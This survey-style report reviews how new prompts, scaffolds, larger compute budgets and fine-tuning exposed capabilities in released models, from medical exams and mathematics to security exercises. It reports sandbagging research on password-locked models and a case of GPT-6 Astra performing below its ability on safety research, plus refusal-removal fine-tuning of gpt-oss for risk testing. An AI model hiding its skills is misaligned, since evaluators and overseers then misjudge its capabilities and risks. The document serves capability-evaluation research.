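By 2023, a common view was that general models couldn't match specialist ones in a field such as medicine without intensive training on specialist material. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 this way. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested this view on GPT-4 without training it further. OpenAI had released the model that March.

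The researchers combined several prompting techniques into a procedure called Medprompt, which *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes in three parts. For each examination question, a program first looks up similar questions and places them in the prompt as solved examples. GPT-4, rather than a doctor, wrote the step-by-step reasoning in these examples. Finally, GPT-4 answers the question several times with the answer options in a different order, and the program combines the results. This last part requires extra computation, so Medprompt involves more than changing the wording of a prompt.

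With Medprompt, GPT-4 achieved the best results so far on all nine sets of medical questions in a standard collection. On MedQA, which uses questions from the American medical licensing examination, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model and was the first to score above 90%. If it got just under 10% of the questions wrong, the specialist model got nearly 14% wrong. Medprompt also needed about a tenth as many model calls as the specialist systems.

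This result came eight months after GPT-4's release. But no test had rated GPT-4 as incapable in medicine, and the same research group had already found that it answered such questions well without special prompts. The result instead overturned an assumption about specialist training. A high exam score also does not show that a model can treat patients, which is a different task under different conditions.

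### Sending the same prompt twice

Simple changes to prompts were still improving released models in 2025. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent models the whole prompt twice in a row and asked them not to reason before answering. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek that were available in February and March 2025. Repetition improved scores significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and lowered them significantly in none.

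The largest reported gain came on the seemingly trivial task of giving the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model released in February 2025, got this right 21% of the time when it received the prompt once and 97% when it received the prompt twice.

Repeating the prompt helps because these models process each word using the words before it, but not those after it. When the list comes before the question, the model can't use the question when it processes the names. In the second copy, every name comes after the question. The researchers also tried padding the prompt with full stops, which didn't help, so the extra length alone wasn't responsible.

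They had designed the task with the names to show off the method, and the gains on ordinary tests were smaller. The method made hardly any difference when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 improvements, 1 deterioration and 22 ties. Models trained to reason often begin by restating the question, which may already have the same effect as the double prompt.

An earlier study, *Asking Again and Again* (2024), tried something very similar and reported that repeating the question neither helped nor harmed in tests on three sets of questions. But it repeated only the question, not the text that came with it. Someone who read it in early 2025 might reasonably have concluded that repetition was useless.

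### Mathematical results from models on the market

This section leaves out the best-known mathematical results of 2026 because they came from models that the public couldn't use. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, and that OpenAI announced ten further results in August from Astra, which it had not yet released. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), internal Claude models at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

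Hi-News.ru's *Как ChatGPT решил задачу, над которой математики бились 60 лет* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old with no mathematical training gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old Erdős problem. ChatGPT found a proof in 80 minutes, using an approach no mathematician had thought of, and the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the result.

In March 2026, two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) says they used a prompting method they had developed on problems like Erdős's. The hypergraph problem was the first that an AI model solved from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, which professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The same month, a mailing-list discussion, *AI Claude solves open problem unsolved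 by Knuth* (2026), described how Claude had solved the odd-numbered cases of a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been unable to solve. The even-numbered cases remained open.

For one result, the prompt is public. On 10 July 2026, the day it fully released GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks from the 1970s. According to Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the model was told not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up, and that it could divide the work among as many as 64 copies. Mathematicians had noticed that models often avoid such problems by pointing out that humans have failed to solve them. A tester who accepted that reply would record a failure even though the model had hardly tried. It is unclear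 how much the instruction not to dismiss the problem contributed to the proof, because the 64 copies and the long working time may have mattered more.

Company employees can also have advantages over ordinary users. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. But Alpöge works at Anthropic (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*), so this is weaker evidence of what customers could get from the model.

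Some claims of this kind have been wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

Even the genuine successes don't show how often the models fail. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures, and often don't disclose the cost, the number of attempts or the prompts. They therefore gave five models the same 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four models solved none.

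### Wrong scores, missing tests and narrow results

The table compares the cases with a known prompt. GPT-3's multiplication is the only one in which the developer itself had published a poor result beforehand. None of the cases overturned a finding that a model lacked a dangerous capability.

| Model and release | Earlier result | New prompt | Later result | Time after release | Same weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
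| GPT-3, 2020 | Failed most multiplication problems | A dialogue that works through the steps | Solved such problems; no overall score | Weeks | Yes |
| text-davinci-002, early 2022 | 17.7% on MultiArith | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | Months | Yes |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Specialist models led on MedQA | Medprompt | Over 90% | 8 months | Yes |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | None; chat models played badly | A game in standard notation | About 1800 Elo | Days | No, the chat models differ |
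| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, February 2025 | 21% at finding a name in a list | The whole prompt twice | 97% | Weeks | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | None | At least 8 hours, up to 64 copies | Proof of a conjecture | Same day | No earlier test to compare |

A surprising new result may mean that earlier testers mistakenly gave the model a low score, but it may also mean that nobody had run the test, or that the old score was correct for the prompt the testers used.

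Kojima and colleagues' results include a misleadingly low score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without written steps and 54.8% with them. Random guessing would get about half the questions right, so 12.7% can't be a measure of the model's ability. When the researchers asked for the answer with the words "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without steps, and adding steps no longer helped. The original wording had probably led to replies that the scoring program couldn't read as a yes or a no.

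Another of their tasks was to work out whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The same change of wording raised the score without written steps from 12.8% to 53.8%, about what guessing would achieve. Adding written steps raised it to 87.8%. The original 12.8% was too low, but the model still couldn't do the task if it had to answer immediately.

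A wrong score can sometimes be spotted in the data, as here, but if a test was never run, there is no data to examine. Nobody can try every task on a general-purpose model, and people tend to skip tasks they expect it to fail. After OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, others gave the same problems to different models. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, this showed that some proofs had been within reach, even without hints, but nobody had looked for them. Knowing which problems could be solved was still an advantage, because the users didn't have to search through hundreds of others.

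Most of the low scores in this section were accurate for the prompts used. GPT-3 solved only 15.6% of the GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt showed no working. It would be wrong to omit that condition and report that GPT-3 couldn't solve word problems. Likewise, the four models that scored zero on the Erdős problems each had one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI separately lists problems solved in its own further attempts with larger budgets or different set-ups, and problems solved elsewhere.

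Testers can reduce this problem by trying more prompts, but they can't tell when they have tried enough. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them did their best to write a prompt with worked steps, but neither could get the model to do the task. A third then wrote one with which the model did it perfectly. Without the third person's prompt, the team would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

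## What have supporting software and more computation revealed in released models?

On its own, a language model can describe how to repair a program but can't open the program's files or test the repair. A scaffold is software that lets the model do both by running commands the model writes. Since 2023, researchers have multiplied released models' scores on programming and security tests by adding scaffolds and allowing more attempts.

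### How a scaffold works

Most scaffolds run the model in a loop. The software sends the model a task and a list of available commands. The model writes a short plan and one command, such as a request to open a file. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text it sends the model next. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, money or tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes).

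In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built such a loop for repairing software. Their scaffold shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and returns at most 50 search results. If an edit contains a serious error, such as wrong indentation, the scaffold rejects it and explains why. The model they used, GPT-4 Turbo, made at least one faulty edit in just over half of the tasks, and without the loop it would have had no chance to correct these mistakes.

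### Why repeated attempts help

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. A tester who tried once would probably record a failure, but 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one success.

The extra attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right answer. A program can often check a software repair by running tests, but there may be no such check for medical advice. Taking the most common of the 20 answers would seldom work, because the right one would appear only about once.

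The attempts must also be independent. A model that always solves the same 5 problems out of 100 and never solves the others also scores 5%, but more attempts won't raise its score. Real results lie between these extremes. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), a study from Palisade Research, reports that GPT-4 solved 47% of a set of security exercises in one attempt and 62% in ten. With a 47% chance of solving each exercise on every attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them in ten.

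### Repairing software

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, October 2023) tested models on 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The model received a description of each problem and some files that a search program had chosen, and had to write the whole fix in one reply. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%.

No model could have done well in this set-up, because the search program found none of the files that needed changing in about 65% of cases, even with the settings that gave Claude 2 its best score. But the search was only part of the difficulty, since Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of cases when the researchers gave it the right files.

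Seven months later, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% with SWE-agent. The newer model doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 1.31% in the original set-up, fewer than Claude 2. Claude 3 Opus, also newer than Claude 2, solved 3.79% in the original set-up and 10.46% with SWE-agent. The latter score is 8.5 points higher than Claude 2's in the original set-up, and the newer model accounts for 1.8 of those points and SWE-agent for 6.7.

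Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary command line on a subset of 300 problems. It solved 2.67% in one reply, 11% with the command line and 18% with SWE-agent's special commands. More than half of the gain therefore came from letting the model run ordinary commands and see the results.

A badly designed tool can be worse than none. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12% of the problems with a search tool that showed results one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. It tended to go through every result, sometimes until it used up its budget or context window.

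### Security exercises for students

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 security exercises at high-school level. In 2023, its creators reported that GPT-4 had solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind used the exercises to assess its Gemini 1.0 models before release, and reported that they solved 24 of 81. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) says that assessment found poor performance and minimal risk. Google's release report, *Gemini* (2023), said that the strongest models could solve various entry-level exercises, but that all of them struggled with exercises that required longer exploration and planning.

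In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues reported solving 81 of 85 exercises, or 95%. They mainly used GPT-4o, and their results show what each change contributed:

- With a basic scaffold and one attempt per exercise, GPT-4o solved 26.
- With the same scaffold and ten attempts, it solved 43.
- With a better scaffold and only five attempts, it solved 79.
- When a newer model, o1-preview, did the planning, the total rose to 81.

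The better scaffold had the model reason before each command, kept a full record of earlier commands and results, and allowed 30 steps instead of 10. It also included programs that had been missing when the model tried to use them. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 but did worse with the basic scaffold, with which GPT-4 had solved 40 of the 85. Almost all the improvement for GPT-4o therefore came from the scaffold and the repeated attempts.

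Turtayev and colleagues didn't test Gemini 1.0, so their results don't show how much it would have improved. They left out 15 exercises, mostly because these depended on internet resources that were no longer available. Counting those as failures would lower the score from 95% to 81%. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data, since the model occasionally submitted the answer to a different exercise.

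Turtayev and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had not found the full extent of the models' abilities. That is fair for these exercises, but success at high-school level doesn't show that a model could help with a serious attack. Google DeepMind's low scores understated what models of that period could do, but its conclusion that the risk was small may still have been right.

### Google's re-test of Meta's benchmark

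Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's security team Project Zero, provide a cleaner comparison because they retested some of the models Meta had tested in CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. Meta had found that no language model did very well, and concluded that models weren't likely to disrupt attack or defence "in their present states". But Meta had required each model to answer immediately, without reasoning or tools. Glazunov and Brand used a scaffold called Naptime, which allowed both and automatically checked whether an answer worked.

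GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the "Buffer Overflow" tests in Meta's evaluation. Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's method 20 times per problem and got 0.20. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. The whole gain came from the Naptime scaffold and the extra attempts.

GPT-4 Turbo's score on the "Advanced Memory Corruption" tests rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand had also improved how the tests detected success. That change alone raised the score for one attempt to 0.32. They then discovered that some problems had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 in 20 attempts without Naptime and 0.55 with it.

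GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, hardly benefited from Naptime on the Buffer Overflow tests, scoring 0.19 without it and 0.21 with it in 20 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, improved from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence explaining the task more clearly. They expected that GPT-3.5 Turbo would improve too, so its low score may not mean that it was too weak to use the tools.

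Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. By November 2024, however, Project Zero had used a system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached a release.

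### Letting models work for longer

Until the models of late 2025, there was little reason to expect much from larger budgets. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo usually solved a software problem quickly or not at all, and suspected that spending more money per problem would hardly help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than usual on their private security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that both groups improved, but models released since November 2025 improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

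Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change a safety assessment. That is a little over five points per doubling, so another five points would require nearly 100 million tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same was true outside security. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than usual. When a model's record of its work became too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget (or over the top of the usual range).

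| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

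Computation may still matter in the two software tests despite their small gains, because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this work, gives a gain of about 25% on these tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, rose more than 600-fold with hardly any effect, perhaps because a model can't test whether its medical advice works.

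The gains also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In that test, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than the newer ones, so a fixed budget that is adequate for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

The models had considerable help in reaching these scores. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and for most tests McFadyen and colleagues counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even without that feedback, the scoring program picked out the correct answer afterwards. Scores on most of the tests fell when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. The results show what a model can produce, but a user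 without an answer key wouldn't always know which answer to trust.

### How much comes from newer models?

AISI also compared seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tenfold increase in budget therefore improved performance much less than 18 months of new models did, but it required no special skill from the user.

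AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving also depend on the token budget. It measures a model's "time horizon", which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with 80% probability. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its security tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the following year or so, it found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three. The estimated horizon of the best current models rose from about 2 hours to 14.

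The small budget had hidden progress because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

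This re-test changed a published conclusion relevant to safety, but that conclusion was about the pace of progress, not whether a particular model was safe to release. Neither AISI nor the teams that ran the earlier re-tests report that a developer withdrew a model or changed its risk rating because of their results.

### When better scaffolds made no difference

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has often faced the objection that its scaffolds are too simple. METR (2026) therefore compared them with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. It measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on its software tasks and used resampling to test how reliable the differences were. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving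 Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens with Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

This is compatible with the large gains from SWE-agent and Naptime, which were measured against baselines where the model had no tools. METR's simple scaffolds already let the model act, see the result and try again. Scaffold designers have also moved towards simpler designs. *SWE-MILE* (2026), which surveys scaffolds for programming, describes a version of SWE-agent that gives the model only a command line.

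METR's comparison may still underestimate the commercial tools, which companies design to work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR thought small changes, such as telling the models not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

An earlier experiment also found little room for improvement. METR (2024) estimated how much modest effort could improve agents (models that act through a scaffold) built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Its changes to the prompts and tools brought only small gains, which weren't statistically significant. METR found that OpenAI's further training had raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

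### Converting gains into training computation

A ten-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in medicine. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys enhancements to finished models and proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training computation would have to increase to improve a model as much as the enhancement does.

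The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. C is the amount of computation used to train a model whose score is measured with the enhancement, and C′ is the estimated amount of training computation that would give an unenhanced model the same score.

For example, writing out reasoning steps raised the score of the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM by more than switching to the 540-billion-weight version did. The larger version took about nine times as much computation to train, so the gain was about 9. When no such pair of models was available, Davidson and colleagues sometimes estimated the gain from a trend. In one mathematics test, 200 times more training computation raised the score by 20 points, and a better way of training a program to check answers raised it by 8. If multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the gain is 200^(8/20), or about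 8.

These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning steps | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Training to use tools such as a calculator and search engine | Over 20 for facts and mathematics, none for translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
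| LATS, a scaffold that explores several courses of action | Over 10 in programming | None | 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The cost of each answer sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose a hundredfold or more. Even then, a single answer cost far less than training a new model, so far more people can afford to enhance a leading model than to build one. The figures exclude human labour.

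### Weaknesses of the measure

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors may have chosen tests that suited their methods. The models they compared also weren't all trained as efficiently as possible. The largest PaLM model, for example, was trained on too little data for its size, so its advantage over the smaller ones was unusually small. This made written reasoning appear to replace more training than it did, and estimates from newer models were smaller.

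A large figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test. The trend formula gave a gain of 1.2 million in mathematics for one combination of fine-tuning and voting among many answers. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates from this formula implausibly high.

The measure works worst for scaffolds. No amount of training lets a model without tools browse the web or operate laboratory equipment, so C′ doesn't exist for these tasks. Davidson and colleagues could give a figure for LATS only because programming exercises can also be done without a scaffold. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5. OpenAI hasn't published the actual amounts.

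The figures for several enhancements also cannot simply be multiplied. If two methods correct the same mistakes, using both may be little better than using one. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how quickly the returns from combining methods diminish.

### Later work on the size and source of the gains

Later research suggests that one number may not be enough to describe an improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, treats the gain as dependent on computation. For example, a method might give a 2-fold gain for a small model and a 20-fold gain for a large one. A figure from 2023 therefore may not hold for a much larger model from 2026.

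According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate. This ratio varies with the task. Larger models gain more per token on long, difficult tasks, and smaller models gain more on easier ones, so running a small model for longer can't always make up the difference.

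Scaffolds can also contain some of the ability that testers attribute to the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had several models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The scaffold GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its accuracy by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scaffolds written by stronger models raised it much further. The techniques most strongly associated with success built the structure of the task into the software. When a stronger model writes such a scaffold, it does part of the task, so the higher score doesn't show that the small model could have done the task all along.

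*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes training models to achieve a scaffold's results without the scaffold. Models of the same size didn't fully succeed, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed or closed the gap. The paper explains this by showing mathematically, under a standard but unproven assumption about computation, that a scaffold searching through many possibilities can solve problems that no model of a certain kind can solve with only brief reasoning. For those problems, trying more prompts without the scaffold would never reveal what the model and scaffold can do together, unless the prompts also let the model reason for longer.

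## What has fine-tuning revealed, and was the capability there before?

A skill that appears after fine-tuning may be old or new, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The number of training examples helps testers judge which it is. If a model fails a programming test, trains on four solutions and then solves hundreds of new problems, it must already have had most of what it needed, because four solutions are too few to teach anyone to program. Testers can therefore use fine-tuning to look for capabilities that an earlier test missed, and a large gain from a little training suggests that there was one. This inference gets weaker as the number of examples grows, and it fails if the test problems resemble the examples so closely that the model could have memorised the answers.

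Testers use two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, so somebody has to be able to produce good ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer only needs to be able to recognise good answers.

### Hiding a skill and recovering it

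Testers rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't tell whether fine-tuning has brought out all of its abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills they knew the models had. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and compared its score with the score it got with the password before fine-tuning.

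A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the correct answers were long, as in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one locked subject usually recovered performance on the others, even when each had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked recovered little.

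The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, regardless of how many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model is better at a task than any available demonstrator, testers may have no good examples to give it.

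Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but the model has to succeed occasionally or there is nothing to reward. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced correct answers. So if a model never succeeds during reinforcement learning, its continued failure is poor evidence that it lacks the skill.

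*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting as ways to recover skills that researchers had hidden in language models. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions. In programming, when the researchers had hidden the skills by a more thorough method, only fine-tuning recovered them.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that skills hidden naturally may be harder to unlock than skills hidden artificially with a password. They had trained their models specifically to do well when given the password, which may have made the good behaviour unusually easy to bring out. They also tried small models that had been locked from the start of training, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Models can also perform below their ability without disclosing it, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done so on some safety research. A model may therefore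 score low on a task it can do, even if nobody has deliberately hidden the skill.

### A thousand worked examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to improve a model that nobody had locked. They took Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, and trained it on 1,000 difficult questions with written reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish.

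| | AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With longer reasoning as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

On the AIME test, which has only 30 problems, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, and longer reasoning added two more.

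Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason during its original training on trillions of pieces of text, and that the fine-tuning examples merely activated this ability. Two of their results fit this explanation. A model trained on all 59,000 examples they had collected solved just one more AIME problem than the model trained on the best 1,000. A grading model marked only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples correct, so the fine-tuned model was probably learning how to work through a problem rather than facts about mathematics.

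But the examples came from a stronger model, and their content mattered. With 1,000 examples chosen at random from the questions that had passed a quality check, the fine-tuned model solved 11 AIME problems instead of 15. The Google model's reasoning may have contained useful methods that Qwen2.5 would never have found by itself.

The researchers also gave the original model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, but it still couldn't match the fine-tuned model. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a vote discards a correct answer that appears only once or twice. To find out whether the original model could reach the solutions, they needed to count the problems it solved at least once.

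### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI used fine-tuning as a safety test before releasing two open-weight models (which anyone can download), gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that tests should also cover how malicious users could modify a model.

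In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company did this with the larger model. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computation, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. The released version had scored about 0% on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so that score did not measure what it knew. The fine-tuned model did better than the experts, who scored roughly 20%.

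The researchers then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though some of the training was aimed at that skill. In separate tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average.

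In cybersecurity, training on 264 exercises raised the score on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Having the model imitate successful solutions, or letting it choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised by the small gains, because the model had already been trained extensively to use tools.

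OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level its safety policy uses for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. The fine-tuned model was generally no better than o3, and other open-weight models already came close to the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities available to the public but wouldn't substantially advance them. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

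Their failure to find much more is better evidence than an ordinary low score because they tried hard, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They acknowledge that they may still have missed something because their training data were limited, their scaffolds were basic, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The comparison with o3 also dates from 2025, and an attacker today could train gpt-oss on answers from much stronger models.

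The main outside check concerned OpenAI's method, not the released model. METR (2025) reviewed the plans and early results before the release and made 17 recommendations, such as testing whether failures were due to refusal or inability. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's own table lists eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent recommendations. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the published scores justify the classification.

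### Exposing and creating a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task without supplying the capability itself. For example, the prompt may ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it may not include a French dictionary. This definition deliberately excludes capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning, so it can't be used to tell which of them the training created.

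Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a test that covers these cases. They ask what range of behaviour the model could practically produce before training, with limited attempts and computation. Training exposes a capability if it makes behaviour within this range more frequent, and creates one if it extends the range. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either.

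They express the first effect with a formula for training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour:

q(y) = p(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and q(y) is the probability after training. R(y) is the reward for the answer, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because p(y) is a factor in the formula, this kind of training can only multiply the probabilities the original model already gave to its answers.

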